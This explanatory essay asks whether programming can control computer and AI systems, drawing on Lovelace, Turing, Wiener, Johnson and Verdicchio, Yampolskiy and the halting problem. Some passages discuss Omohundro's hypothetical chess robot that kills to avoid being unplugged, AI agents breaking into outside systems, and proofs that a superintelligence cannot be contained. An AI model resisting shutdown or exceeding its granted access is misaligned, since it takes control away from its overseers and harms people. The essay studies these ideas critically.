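# Whether programming is enough to control computer systems, and why their unpredictability makes people fear AI

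## The question and its terms

Whether programming is enough to control a computer system is a question for computer science and the philosophy of technology. A program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out, but the programmers who write the instructions often cannot say in advance what the machine will do. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this difficulty greater and more public. The subject includes the technical question of what programmers can guarantee and the psychological question of why people fear machines they cannot predict.

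### The claim and its origin

In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio link the two parts of the question in one chain of thought. People who do not know how computers work hear that a machine has autonomy and picture something with free will and interests of its own. They infer that programming "will be insufficient to control such entities", meaning that it will not ensure that the entities behave only in specified ways. They then fear unpredictable behaviour, by which the paper means behaviour that serves the entities' own interests. *AI Anxiety* (2017), a shorter companion paper that appeared online five months later, presents almost the same chain. It refers to "programming that is insufficient to control computational entities" but omits the remark about self-interest. The omission matters because suspecting that a machine has designs of its own is a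 different fear from merely being unable to tell what it will do next.

Both papers report this chain to criticise it. Johnson, of the University of Virginia, and Verdicchio, of the University of Bergamo, blame public anxiety about AI on three mistakes: leaving out the people who build, deploy and maintain the machines, confusing computer autonomy with human autonomy, and imagining the end of a technological path without the steps that lead there. They hold that machines stay within the bounds of their programming and hardware, but they think people have reason to worry about whoever puts "inadequately bounded AI" into use.

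Even a correct explanation of why people believe that programming cannot control a machine would not show that the belief is false. Someone may believe it because they imagine that the machine has free will, and it may still be true for reasons that have to do with code, data and mathematics.

### A complete rule with an unknown result

A computational entity is anything whose operation consists of running a program, whether a phone application, the software of a robot or an AI model. The simplest example in *Reframing AI Discourse* is a program that trades shares. It receives data about companies from a server as input, compares the companies by criteria in its code, and buys shares in the best one. The designers wrote the whole rule, but they cannot predict which shares the program will buy because the choice depends on market data that did not exist when they wrote the rule and that they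 may never see.

Strictly, compile time is when a program called a compiler translates written code into instructions the machine can carry out. Johnson and Verdicchio use the term more loosely, for the time when a person writes the code. Run time is when the machine carries out the instructions. Johnson and Verdicchio contrast the trading agent with a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers. The prime-number program needs no input, so its code alone determines everything it will do, whereas the trading agent's code determines only how it will respond to whatever input arrives at run time.

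If two companies tie for best, the designers can make the agent message its user and wait for an answer, or they can write a rule that picks the first company alphabetically, the oldest, the newest, or one at random. An agent with such a rule runs without human intervention, and Johnson and Verdicchio count it as more autonomous than one that must wait for its user. They add that autonomy requires more than the absence of human intervention, since the prime-number printer also runs without it. Computational autonomy therefore means choosing a course of action at run time, based on inputs and without human intervention, and it does not involve free will. A watering system that measures soil humidity has more of this autonomy than one that runs on a timer.

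### Sources of unpredictability

A system is unpredictable to an observer who cannot tell in advance what it will do, given the information and time they have. This can happen for several reasons.

People often can't predict what a system will do because they don't have its input. Anyone who knew the trading agent's criteria and had the same market data could work out what it would buy, provided the software had no faults. Autonomy makes this kind of ignorance common, because people hand a task to a machine so that they don't have to watch it. If a watering robot serves every garden in the area, its owners can guess that it is working in one of them, but not which one.

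Someone who has all the data may also be unable to predict what the agent will do because they don't know its code. If the agent breaks ties alphabetically, the programmer can immediately tell which of two tied companies it will buy, while a user who doesn't know the rule could study both companies for a week and still not know.

Random numbers also make a program's behavior unpredictable to its programmer. A pseudo-random generator applies a mathematical function to a value such as the milliseconds on the computer's clock. Its output looks patternless, but a person who knew the function and the exact starting time could compute it. A "true" random generator draws on a physical event. Johnson and Verdicchio describe a device that sends light at a half-mirror and records a 0 or a 1 according to the path each photon takes, which nobody can predict. Engineers introduce randomness on purpose.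 In experiments that Johnson and Verdicchio also describe, Google's engineers had computers add small random values to the movements of robotic arms learning to open a door, and keep the movements that worked best.

A computation can also be too long for a person to follow. Someone with a pencil can confirm that the hundredth prime is 541 but could not work out the billionth, even though the code for finding it is just as short and involves no input or chance. The physicist Stephen Wolfram uses the phrase "computational irreducibility" for processes that have no shortcut, so the only way to learn the result is to run them. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises an article in which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applies the idea to AI, arguing that people may know the end goal of a complex system and still be unable to say what steps it will take to get there.

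The last source is learning. In explicit programming, a programmer writes the instructions that determine a system's behaviour. Most current AI models are instead learned systems, whose behaviour depends on numbers that no person wrote. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these models as layers of simple processing nodes, joined by connections whose strengths are called "weights", and explains how training sets those weights. The model produces an output for each example it receives. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance, and the process repeats over a very large body of data. The designers write the code that runs the network, choose the data, decide what counts as an error and write the procedure that corrects it, but they do not write the resulting behaviour, which depends on the weights. A designer can print out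 every weight and still be unable to tell from them what the model will do with a new question.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) makes the same point about the company's own models. It states that people do not program the models directly, that the models learn their own strategies for solving problems, and that the developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do. According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a model that learns to predict text drawn from many different tasks must in effect learn to perform those tasks, so even the types of things it can do are hard to foresee. The essay also says that such systems may give different outputs for the same input. This variation comes from random numbers and would remain even if researchers understood every weight.

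More knowledge would remove some of these obstacles but not others. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) expresses this difference mathematically by defining unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any predictor from a given family can reach within set limits on computing power, data and time. If the system and its surroundings involve no chance, and the family includes every computable function, the error can in principle fall to zero, though finding the perfect predictor may be intractable. If chance is involved, some error remains. For a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the best forecast is a 0.7 probability of heads on every toss, and its average squared error is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21, however long anyone studies the coin.

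Psychologists call uncertainty epistemic if it can be removed and aleatory if it cannot, and people do not always notice which kind they face, or how much of it. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) showed participants twenty verdicts by a simple program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The participants then guessed its verdicts on new sentences and rated how predictable they found the program. When the researchers added random noise to the program, the guesses got worse but the ratings did not fall. Explaining the verdicts changed the ratings but not the accuracy of the guesses. The ratings did help to predict who guessed correctly. Still, the experiment shows, for a deliberately simple program, that how well people can predict a machine may differ from how predictable it feels to them, and any fear would presumably depend on the feeling.

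### Prediction and control

Predicting each action of a system is harder than predicting that it will stay within a limit. A chess program may examine millions of positions and choose a move that its programmer, a weaker player, would never have considered. But the code first lists the legal moves and then chooses from that list. As long as the listing code is correct, the programmer can be certain that the next move will be legal without knowing what it will be. Johnson and Verdicchio mention that AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, made moves that surprised its creators. Those moves were still within the rules of Go. A programmer could not be certain that the next move would be legal if the system had only learned from records of games and had no list of legal moves in its code.

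The distinction affects how much follows from arguments that AI is unpredictable. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans, even if they know its final goals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) adds the caveat that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. Even if the proof is sound, it concerns specific actions, so a limit on those actions could still hold, and people could still know that it holds.

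For many purposes, a limit is also what people need to know. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of passengers about to set off for the mountains in a self-driving car, in rain and fog. They want an estimate of whether they will arrive safely, not a forecast of every turn of the wheel. The paper also describes six hypothetical cars with the same average performance, 62.5 per cent. One car's performance depends only on how winding the road is, so a passenger with a map can tell when not to use it. Another fails in a pattern that neither bends nor fog explain. This second car has the larger predictability gap, which is the difference between what people can predict about a system and what they would need to predict to rely on it.

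*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* takes control to mean that people can at any moment halt a system, overrule its decisions and correct its actions, so that it stays within its operating conditions. In the claim that Johnson and Verdicchio report, control has a stricter meaning, which is ensuring that a system behaves only in specified ways. This requires a statement of what the system must and must not do, precise enough to check, and a way to make the system conform to it. Good prediction does not provide a way to do that. Under the formal definition of unpredictability, a machine that always produced the worst possible outcome would be perfectly predictable, but its owners would not have it under control.

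Control also differs from bounded behaviour, which is behaviour that stays within what the program, the hardware and the access granted to the machine make possible. A Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, takes a path its owner cannot foresee, but it will not fly, because it has no parts to fly with. Such limits are useful, but the trading agent's may be far too wide. If its designers forget to cap its spending and a faulty server keeps reporting the same bargain, the agent may buy until the account is empty. Every purchase follows from the code, although the designers never specified or wanted the total. People who say that a machine can only do what its program allows are usually right that its behaviour is bounded, but the disagreement is about whether anyone has set the right bounds.

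One crowdworker whom Schuff and colleagues interviewed came close to this distinction without using its terms. This person would not trust a system that behaved randomly unless it was "controlled random", such as a program that picks at random from a set of pictures. Somebody has chosen the pictures, so it does not much matter which one the program picks.

### Two questions and the evidence for each

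The chain therefore contains two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether programming is enough to control computational entities, in the strict sense of keeping them to a specification. Philosophical argument can clarify what this claim means and whether the reasoning behind it is valid. Mathematical proof can establish that no general method could do certain things for all programs, though someone may still be able to do them for a particular program. Verified software, which engineers have proved to meet a specification, provides evidence about particular programs. For learned systems, the evidence has to come largely from experiments in which researchers set a goal and observe how the system reaches it, and from studies of how well people and tests predict a model's behaviour. Recorded incidents show what has gone wrong outside the laboratory, but they are a poor guide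 to how often, because nobody keeps a matching record of when nothing went wrong.

The other question is whether unpredictability frightens people and, if so, why. Johnson and Verdicchio defend the psychological steps in their argument without citing an experiment or a survey. The only direct way to find out whether unpredictability causes fear is to run experiments that vary how predictable a machine is and measure the fear that follows. Surveys can show how many people are afraid and what reasons they give, and studies of news coverage can show whether the public hears about AI in terms of autonomy and lost control.

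## The argument that a machine does only what it was programmed to do

The oldest argument that programming is enough to control a computer is that a computer carries out instructions people gave it, so it seems unable to do anything they did not tell it to do. Ada Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator* (1843) contains the best-known statement of this argument, and writers have debated it ever since. They often disagree because "what people told it to do" can mean the instructions alone or everything that follows from them.

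### Lovelace's note and Turing's surprises

Lovelace was describing the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that the mathematician Charles Babbage designed but never completed. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Lovelace thought people could give the engine its orders without knowing what the results would be. Her main example is a procedure for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many mathematical formulas. The engine computes each number from the earlier ones and can continue indefinitely. Nobody needs to work out the answer beforehand: "Provided we know the series of operations to be gone through, that is sufficient." She even suggested giving the engine invented rules to obtain numbers that people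 would not otherwise have thought of, though she doubted that these would be much use. Punched cards held the program, and she admitted that however reliable the mechanism, "the cards may give it wrong orders". Her claim that people supply the procedure therefore allows for unforeseen results and for mistakes in the procedure.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replied to a version of Ada Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines surprised him very often, mostly because he had calculated too little or too carelessly what they would do. He attributed the opposite view to a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

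Turing also described a small program he had put on the Manchester computer. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict a new one. Trying every possible number at two seconds each would take more than 500 million years. But Turing, who had written the program, could have worked out any output by hand, so it was unpredictable only to people who had not seen the code.

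In an essay published in The American Scholar in about 2020, Halpern defends Lovelace and argues that surprise is not evidence of anything about the machine. He imagines a magician who promises to make an elephant vanish behind a curtain. The audience will be surprised whether the elephant is gone or still there when the curtain opens. Halpern is right that a machine is not original just because Turing's careless arithmetic led him to expect a different result. But originality hardly matters for control, because a programmer who cannot foresee where the instructions lead may fail to prevent a harmful result.

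Turing had a better reply to Lovelace in his remarks on learning. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly by rewards and punishments. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside the machine, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing also asked how a machine's rules can change if they already determine how it will respond to anything that happens to it. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed while learning changes other, more temporary ones, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. The claim that a machine does only what it was programmed to do is true of the fixed rules, but much of a learning machine's behaviour depends on the temporary ones.

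### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Ten years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, turned the point into a warning. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) rejected outright the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Wiener accepted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they may not understand it in time, just as a driver who reacts too slowly will hit a wall even though the brakes work.

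Wiener's evidence came from programs that played checkers. A simple program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move. A learning program also periodically reviews past games and changes the weights to those that would have best fitted the games it won. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, such a program could beat the person who had written it, and he concluded that it had escaped its maker's "completely effective control".

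Checkers does not support so strong a conclusion. A program that beats its author still makes only legal moves, and the author loses only a game. Wiener's imagined cases are more worrying. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner by making bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games may learn to win on points even if the nation does not survive, because the scoring rules do not match what the country wants. In both cases the machine follows its program exactly, but somebody has chosen the wrong objective and nobody notices soon enough.

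Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written a famous checkers program of this kind, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he writes that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out nothing that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He says that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

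The phrase "subsidiary intentions" covers the learned weights in the checkers program, since Samuel had written the rule for adjusting them. It also covers the unsaleable bottles, because making them follows from the instruction to maximise output. Samuel and Wiener can therefore both be right. Wiener's comparison of machines to intelligent slaves invited a reply about the will, but the factory in his example does damage without having a will. Samuel did not come to share Wiener's view. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on another of Wiener's papers and called it "level-headed" in contrast to later work such as the *Science* article. In his covering letter, Samuel mentioned how hard it was to disagree so much with Wiener and still write a satisfactory review.

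According to a 1977 article in Creative Computing, a computer gets its abilities from its program, but the programmer still cannot accurately predict what it will do. The program may make the computer's behaviour depend on its task and surroundings, and it may diagnose its own failures and change itself in response.

### Johnson and Verdicchio's version

Johnson and Verdicchio worked out Samuel's side of the dispute in more detail. Their argument has four steps:

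1. A machine can act only if its software contains an instruction for the act and its hardware contains an actuator, such as a wheel or an arm, that can perform it.
2. People supplied the instruction and the actuator, either directly or by building a system that learned the instruction.
3. The machine's possible acts therefore have limits, even if nobody can predict which of them it will perform.
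4. People who are afraid of the machine should therefore direct their fear at those who build and deploy it.

Johnson and Verdicchio's Roomba is limited by its software as well as its parts. An engineer who read the software and found no operation for computing the square root of 2 could be sure that the robot would never compute it. They think learning makes no difference. They imagine a future Roomba with a camera, which learns from its owner's complaints not to vacuum up pieces of Lego. The complaints are just new input to software that people wrote, and the robot still stays within the limits of its program and parts.

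Johnson and Verdicchio argue that people miss this because of "sociotechnical blindness", their term for overlooking the people and institutions that make a system and keep it working. A trading program is only code, and it has effects because people connect it to a stock exchange, maintain the computers and treat its output as a purchase. A story in which trading programs carry on after everyone has lost interest in making money leaves out what gives trading its meaning. They say that stories in which AI takes over the world leave out the many decisions about research, design and use that people would have to make first.

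Their main target is a chess-playing robot that Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, described in a chapter of the collection *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The robot has a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, and the score depends only on chess. Omohundro argues that if someone tries to unplug the robot, it will kill to protect itself, because the rule attaches no penalty to murder. He argues that it will also look for money and computing power, and may break into computers and rob banks to get them.

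Johnson and Verdicchio respond that a chess-playing robot could not stab someone unless it had an arm that could hold a knife, software to move the arm, and sensors to locate both the victim and its own parts. Playing chess requires none of these, so somebody would have had to add them or give the robot the means of acquiring them. They also object that "self-protection" and "drive" are metaphors taken from living things, and that such words do not mean the same thing for a robot as for a person.

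The question about the knife is a good one, but the objection to the metaphor misses Omohundro's reasoning. Suppose a program ranks plans by the expected number of chess wins. Being unplugged leads to no more wins, and preventing it might lead to a hundred, so the program ranks prevention higher without any fear of death. To do this, it needs a model of the world that includes the plug and the person reaching for it, and a set of possible actions that includes interfering. An ordinary chess program has neither, since it represents only the board. Whether Omohundro's robot is dangerous therefore depends on what its designers let it represent and do, which is close to what Johnson and Verdicchio say.

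### Instructions that nobody wrote

A processor does nothing without an instruction, but an engineer may not be able to tell from reading the instructions what the machine will never do. Suppose the Roomba's code contains a loop that divides 2 by a number, averages the result with that number, and repeats the process with the average. Starting from 1, the loop gives 1.5, then about 1.4167 and 1.4142, which is the square root of 2 to four decimal places. Someone searching the code for a square-root operation would find only addition, division and repetition. To rule out an act, the engineer has to understand what all the code does together, and Rice's theorem shows that no general method can settle such questions for every program.

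With a learned system, reading the code helps even less. A language model performs the same kinds of multiplication and addition whether it is producing a recipe or a command to delete a folder. The difference comes from the input and the weights, so an engineer could not make deletion impossible by removing a line of code. Halpern admits in The American Scholar that nobody knows which features a program that has learned to recognise cats uses. It might, he says, rely on a pixel in the upper right corner that happened to be "on" in every training picture. He expects researchers to find out, after which the program will seem like ordinary software. But until they do, its makers cannot say how it will classify a picture of a cat without that pixel.

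Johnson and Verdicchio say that an instruction may enter a robot's memory indirectly, through machine learning. This keeps their second step true but changes its meaning, because people "supplied" the instruction only by setting up the process that produced it, much as a dog breeder is responsible for a puppy's temperament without having designed it. Some AI researchers make the same point by saying that AI models are grown rather than built. The comparison describes training fairly, but it can mislead, because developers can copy a model, retrain it, or put ordinary code around it that blocks some of its outputs, all without knowing how the model works.

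In *Developing a Grounded View of AI* (2025), Huawei researchers Mao and Hong argue that conventional software and AI models differ in what engineers can check. An engineer designs conventional software to meet a specification, and its quality is how closely it conforms. If the output sometimes varies, the engineer can measure how far it falls from the expected output and put a statistical limit on the error. But for most of the questions people ask an AI model, such as how to fix a broken lamp, nobody has defined a single expected answer, so the engineer cannot measure the error or assume that it follows a familiar statistical pattern.

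This argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and it applies best to open-ended answers. A company can still specify part of a model's behaviour precisely. For example, it can require a person's approval for every payment the model makes and enforce that rule with conventional code. Mao and Hong cast doubt on whether a company can specify all of a model's behaviour. If "programmed" means that somebody stated in advance what the system should do in each case, most of what a language model does was not programmed.

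The opposing view remains common. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, defends it in a reply to the physicist Max Tegmark, who had compared the development of AI to an approaching meteorite. The group argues that machines have no values, so people have to tell them what to value and how much. It says a machine could act against its program only if it were alive, able to sustain and reproduce itself without human help. Even if this is right, it does little to rule out harm from a machine like Wiener's bottle factory, which never acts against its program. Halpern, who agrees with the group, grants that robots will do exactly what people have told them to do, which is not necessarily what people want.

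### How wide the bounds are

Limits on what a machine can do are reassuring only if they rule out harmful acts. A chess program usually has a few dozen legal moves at most in any position, and none of them can hurt anyone. Johnson and Verdicchio apply the same reasoning to Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned to post racial slurs on Twitter. They point out that only the content of its posts was unpredictable, and that it did not learn to do other things, such as use internet banking.

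Many current AI agents have much wider bounds because their developers give them a command line, which runs any instructions typed into it. A command of 100 characters, using the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard, can take about 10¹⁹⁷ different forms. Nearly all are gibberish, but the rest include commands to copy files, send messages, install software, and write and run a new program. The agent can therefore add instructions that no person wrote or read. Johnson and Verdicchio would still trace the new program back to a human designer, as they do with a robot whose goal came from another machine. They would be right, but that designer may have no idea what the program does.

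Internet access also weakens the reply to Omohundro. Asking about the knife works against the stabbing example, because stabbing needs an arm. But breaking into a computer needs only a network connection, and AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026. An agent that can send messages and make payments may even hire people to do things it lacks the parts to do itself.

None of this refutes the claim that machines have bounds. Somebody chose to connect the agent to the internet and could have chosen not to. Johnson and Verdicchio concede that people may adopt "inadequately bounded AI", that such AI can go out of human control, and that switching it off will have worse consequences as people come to depend on it. They add that the possibility is "already quite real for certain systems of today". They therefore disagree with those who fear AI much less than their talk of alarmism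 suggests. Both sides accept that control can fail, but Johnson and Verdicchio insist that human decisions will have led to the failure.

### Yampolskiy's argument from intelligence

Yampolskiy claims that nobody can foresee every action of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person, even if they know its goals. He supports this with a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

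The proof treats predicting a decision as the same ability as reaching it unaided, but someone may be able to predict a decision they could not have reached themselves. If a system involves no chance, someone could predict its decision by running a copy of it on the same inputs. A novice who has memorised a chess opening may predict a grandmaster's first ten moves. A fairer conclusion would be that people relying on their own reasoning will sometimes be wrong about a system that reasons better than they do. The proof does not show how often they will be wrong, or whether the mistakes will matter.

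Yampolskiy also gives the examples of Deep Blue, which played chess, and AlphaZero, which played Go. Their developers knew that each system would try to win, but not which move it would make at each turn. He thinks developers of more general AI will be in the same position, with more at stake, because there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world and most of them are unsafe. He doesn't prove this last claim, but an earlier example of his helps explain it. A machine instructed to make everyone happy might perform lobotomies, or use surgery to give people permanent smiles. Johnson and Verdicchio answer this as they answered Omohundro. They say the machine would need commands and actuators for each of these acts, and that imagining it could do without them is believing in magic.

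Yampolskiy also quotes writers who think that much would remain predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that the values of a superintelligence's creators would largely determine what it did with the world. The physicist Michael Nielsen would start by excluding whatever the laws of physics forbid. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who work on the theory of advanced AI, say that people may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design, even if they cannot predict its exact actions. This last proposal would help most with control, but it requires a design that people can inspect, and the weights of a learned system do not yet provide one.

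Yampolskiy concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, because it is unpredictable. His proof does not establish that complete safety is impossible, because a limit on a system's actions can hold even when nobody can predict what the system will do within it. His conclusion also requires the premise that no reliable limit can exclude the dangerous actions. Johnson and Verdicchio need the premise that people can find and enforce such a limit, which is harder to take for granted the more a system can do.

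### Responsibility and control

The argument that machines do only what people programmed them to do is most convincing when it is about responsibility. Johnson and Verdicchio use it against the idea of a "responsibility gap", which the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to save battery power by galloping and then runs into a child. He says nobody could have foreseen this, so nobody can fairly be blamed. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that designers who gave the dog the ability to gallop and the goal of saving power should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles.

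That answer is fair for a galloping robot, since any designer can think of obstacles, but less fair for an agent with a command line, because nobody can list everything it should avoid. Even so, a person who releases a system knowing that its behaviour is hard to foresee is responsible for taking the risk, just as a tiger's owner cannot escape blame for an attack by saying that tigers are unpredictable. Halpern, in The American Scholar, notes that the programmer may be long gone or impossible to identify. He would still hold either the programmer or the commander who sent the robot responsible, and never the robot. The Internet Governance Project says the same of weapons that select their own targets, because people build the weapon and define the kind of target it looks for.

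Even if a machine does only what it was programmed to do, people can have reason to fear the machine as well as its builders and owners. The Internet Governance Project compares a drone that kills people by accident to a train that runs out of control. A passenger on such a train has as good a reason to fear the train as to blame the railway company.

Identifying the people responsible for a system also does not show that they can make it meet its specification. Halpern compares leaving a decision to the designer, who has time to test and revise, with leaving it to an operator, who knows the situation but may panic. He says a missile-defence system is too complex for its operators to correct during an attack, so people's lives will depend on what the designers built into it. The designers can accept full responsibility for such a system and still not know whether its program is correct. To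 find out before anyone depends on it, they would need a way to determine what the program will do in situations nobody has tried.

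## What mathematics proves about predicting programs

No tool can predict what every possible program will do. In 1936 Alan Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently proved that no tool can even determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Later results extend this to almost every question about a program's behaviour. Some writers conclude that nobody could control an advanced AI, but whether that follows depends on exactly what the theorems rule out.

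### The halting problem

A program halts if it finishes its work and stops. Some programs never halt, because they repeat instructions until a condition is met, and it never is. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt on that input. Running the program answers the question only if it halts, because a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day or never.

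Turing worked with an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, which follows a table of rules and has an endless tape for its memory. In modern terms, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that somebody has written a program called Halts. It takes the text of any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers "yes" if that program halts on that input and "no" if it runs forever.
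2. The text of a program is data like any other, so a program can receive a program's text as input, even its own.
3. Use Halts to build a new program called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and uses Halts to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text. If the answer is "yes", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "no", Contrary stops.
4. Run Contrary on its own text. If Halts answers "yes" for this case, Contrary loops forever, so the answer was wrong. If Halts answers "no", Contrary stops, so the answer was wrong again.
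5. Halts therefore gets at least one case wrong, and no program can do what step 1 supposes.

The proof holds however fast the computer or skilled the programmer, so neither better hardware nor a cleverer AI will get around it. Mathematicians call the halting problem undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly in every case.

Many cases are still easy. A program with no loops always halts. If a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a million, one at a time, another program can recognise the pattern, apply the formula n(n + 1)/2 and get 500,000,500,000 without running the first. Some compilers make substitutions of this kind. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) overlooks such cases when it infers from the halting problem that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". The theorem also doesn't show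 that people can predict programs better than machines can, since nobody has a general method for the halting problem either.

### Rice's theorem

People usually care less about whether a program stops than about whether it will leak a password or delete a file. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that such questions are undecidable too. Rice's theorem covers every property of programs that is behavioural, meaning it depends only on what a program does, and non-trivial, meaning it is true of some programs and false of others. Having fewer than a hundred lines is not a behavioural property, and anyone can check it by counting.

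The theorem follows from the halting problem. Suppose there were a checker that could correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever deletes a certain file. Take any program A and any input x, and write a new program T that does two things in order:

1. It runs A on x inside a simulation, where nothing A does can touch the real file.
2. It deletes the file.

T deletes the file if and only if A halts on x. Giving T's text to the checker would therefore reveal whether A halts on x, without anyone having to run T. Because A could be any program and x any input, the checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

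The same construction works for any other non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. Suppose a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks the property. (If it has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead, since reversing the answers of a checker for one gives a checker for the other.) Because the property is non-trivial, some other program, B, must have it. Let T simulate A on x and then behave like B. If A halts on x, T has the property because B does. If A never halts, T does nothing forever and lacks it. A checker for the property would again solve the halting problem.

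*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of checking whether a program accepts exactly one input. This matters for security because a login program with a back door accepts a secret password as well as the owner's. By Rice's theorem, no general method can find every such back door in every program.

### A readable program with an unknown result

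The programs in these proofs are artificial, but a very short and ordinary-looking program can also defeat prediction:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
delete the file
```

The program tests the even numbers in order. For each number, it tries every prime up to half of it and checks whether the number minus that prime is also prime. It moves on once it finds a pair, such as 2 + 2 for 4, 3 + 3 for 6 or 3 + 5 for 8. It leaves the loop and deletes the file only if it reaches an even number that is not the sum of two primes.

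Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from letters between Christian Goldbach and Leonhard Euler in 1742, is that no such number exists. Computers have confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Larger numbers also tend to have more ways of passing the test (100 already has six), so there is good reason to expect the file is safe, but nobody has proved the conjecture. According to 新智元's *中国网友集结AI军团，正式挑战哥德巴赫猜想！进度条已过半* (2026), in December 2026 volunteers in China were organising AI agents to look for a proof.

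The Goldbach program takes no input, uses no random numbers and does not learn, and a beginner can follow every line. Its author still cannot say whether it will ever delete the file. Finding the billionth prime is also impractical by hand, but a computer will eventually do it, whereas running the Goldbach program may never give an answer.

Controlling the program is much easier than predicting it. Checking a billion even numbers a second, the program would need about 63 years to get past those that other computers have already confirmed. Someone who switches it off after a day can be certain that the file will survive, knowing only that the conjecture holds for the numbers already confirmed.

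### Whether a superintelligence will cause harm

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the same kind of proof to a superintelligence. They make generous assumptions, including that the engineers have a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. The superintelligence is a program R, and its input D is the state of the world. A control program must block R if running it on D would harm people, and let it run otherwise. To do this, the control program needs a procedure, Harm, that correctly determines whether R will cause harm when it runs on D.

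The paper then applies the file-deletion argument to harming people. It describes a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine and an input, runs the machine on the input, and then performs an operation called HarmHumans. Running the machine is harmless because it has no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if the machine halts. A version of Harm that worked for every program would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

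Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence's program can simulate any Turing machine and that its language contains at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every instance.

That conclusion is correct, but it has little to do with intelligence. HaltHarm isn't intelligent, and the same proof would cover a garden sprinkler's controller if it could run any program people loaded into it and the sprinkler could hurt someone. The ability to simulate any program is also harmless by itself. A computer with a screen and no network connection has that ability, up to the size of its memory, but it can't fire a missile. As with Johnson and Verdicchio's question about who gave the chess robot a knife, much depends on whether someone has given the machine a way to do harm. People give an agent such a way when they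 let it send messages and spend money.

The paper also states that a solution to the harm problem must simulate the superintelligence. The proof does not need this claim, which is false in general. A checker can sometimes prove a fact about every run of a program without simulating any of them, just as we can prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n without calculating any cases. The expression equals n(n + 1), and one of two neighbouring whole numbers is always even.

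Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They point out that people use smartphones every day with no proof that opening an app will not start a nuclear war. They also write that approximate methods may make the error rate in judging whether a machine is harmful arbitrarily small, though never zero. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an earlier preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), has the same proof without the remark about approximate methods. Neither version distinguishes between blocking a harmless program, which is a nuisance, and allowing a harmful one, which is dangerous. The theorem does not prevent engineers from building a checker that sometimes blocks harmless programs but never allows harmful ones.

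### Processes without a shortcut

The halting problem is about what a program will eventually do, while Wolfram's computational irreducibility is about how much work it takes to find out what a process will do by a given step, even if the process is certain to reach that step.

His best-known example, Rule 30, starts with a row of white cells and one black cell. The colour of each cell in the next row depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. The new cell is black if the left one is black and the other two are white, or if the left one is white and at least one of the other two is black. Repeating the rule gives a triangle of black and white cells. The middle column, including the starting cell, begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and nobody has found a pattern in it. Nobody knows a much better way to find the colour of its millionth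 cell than working through the rows above it.

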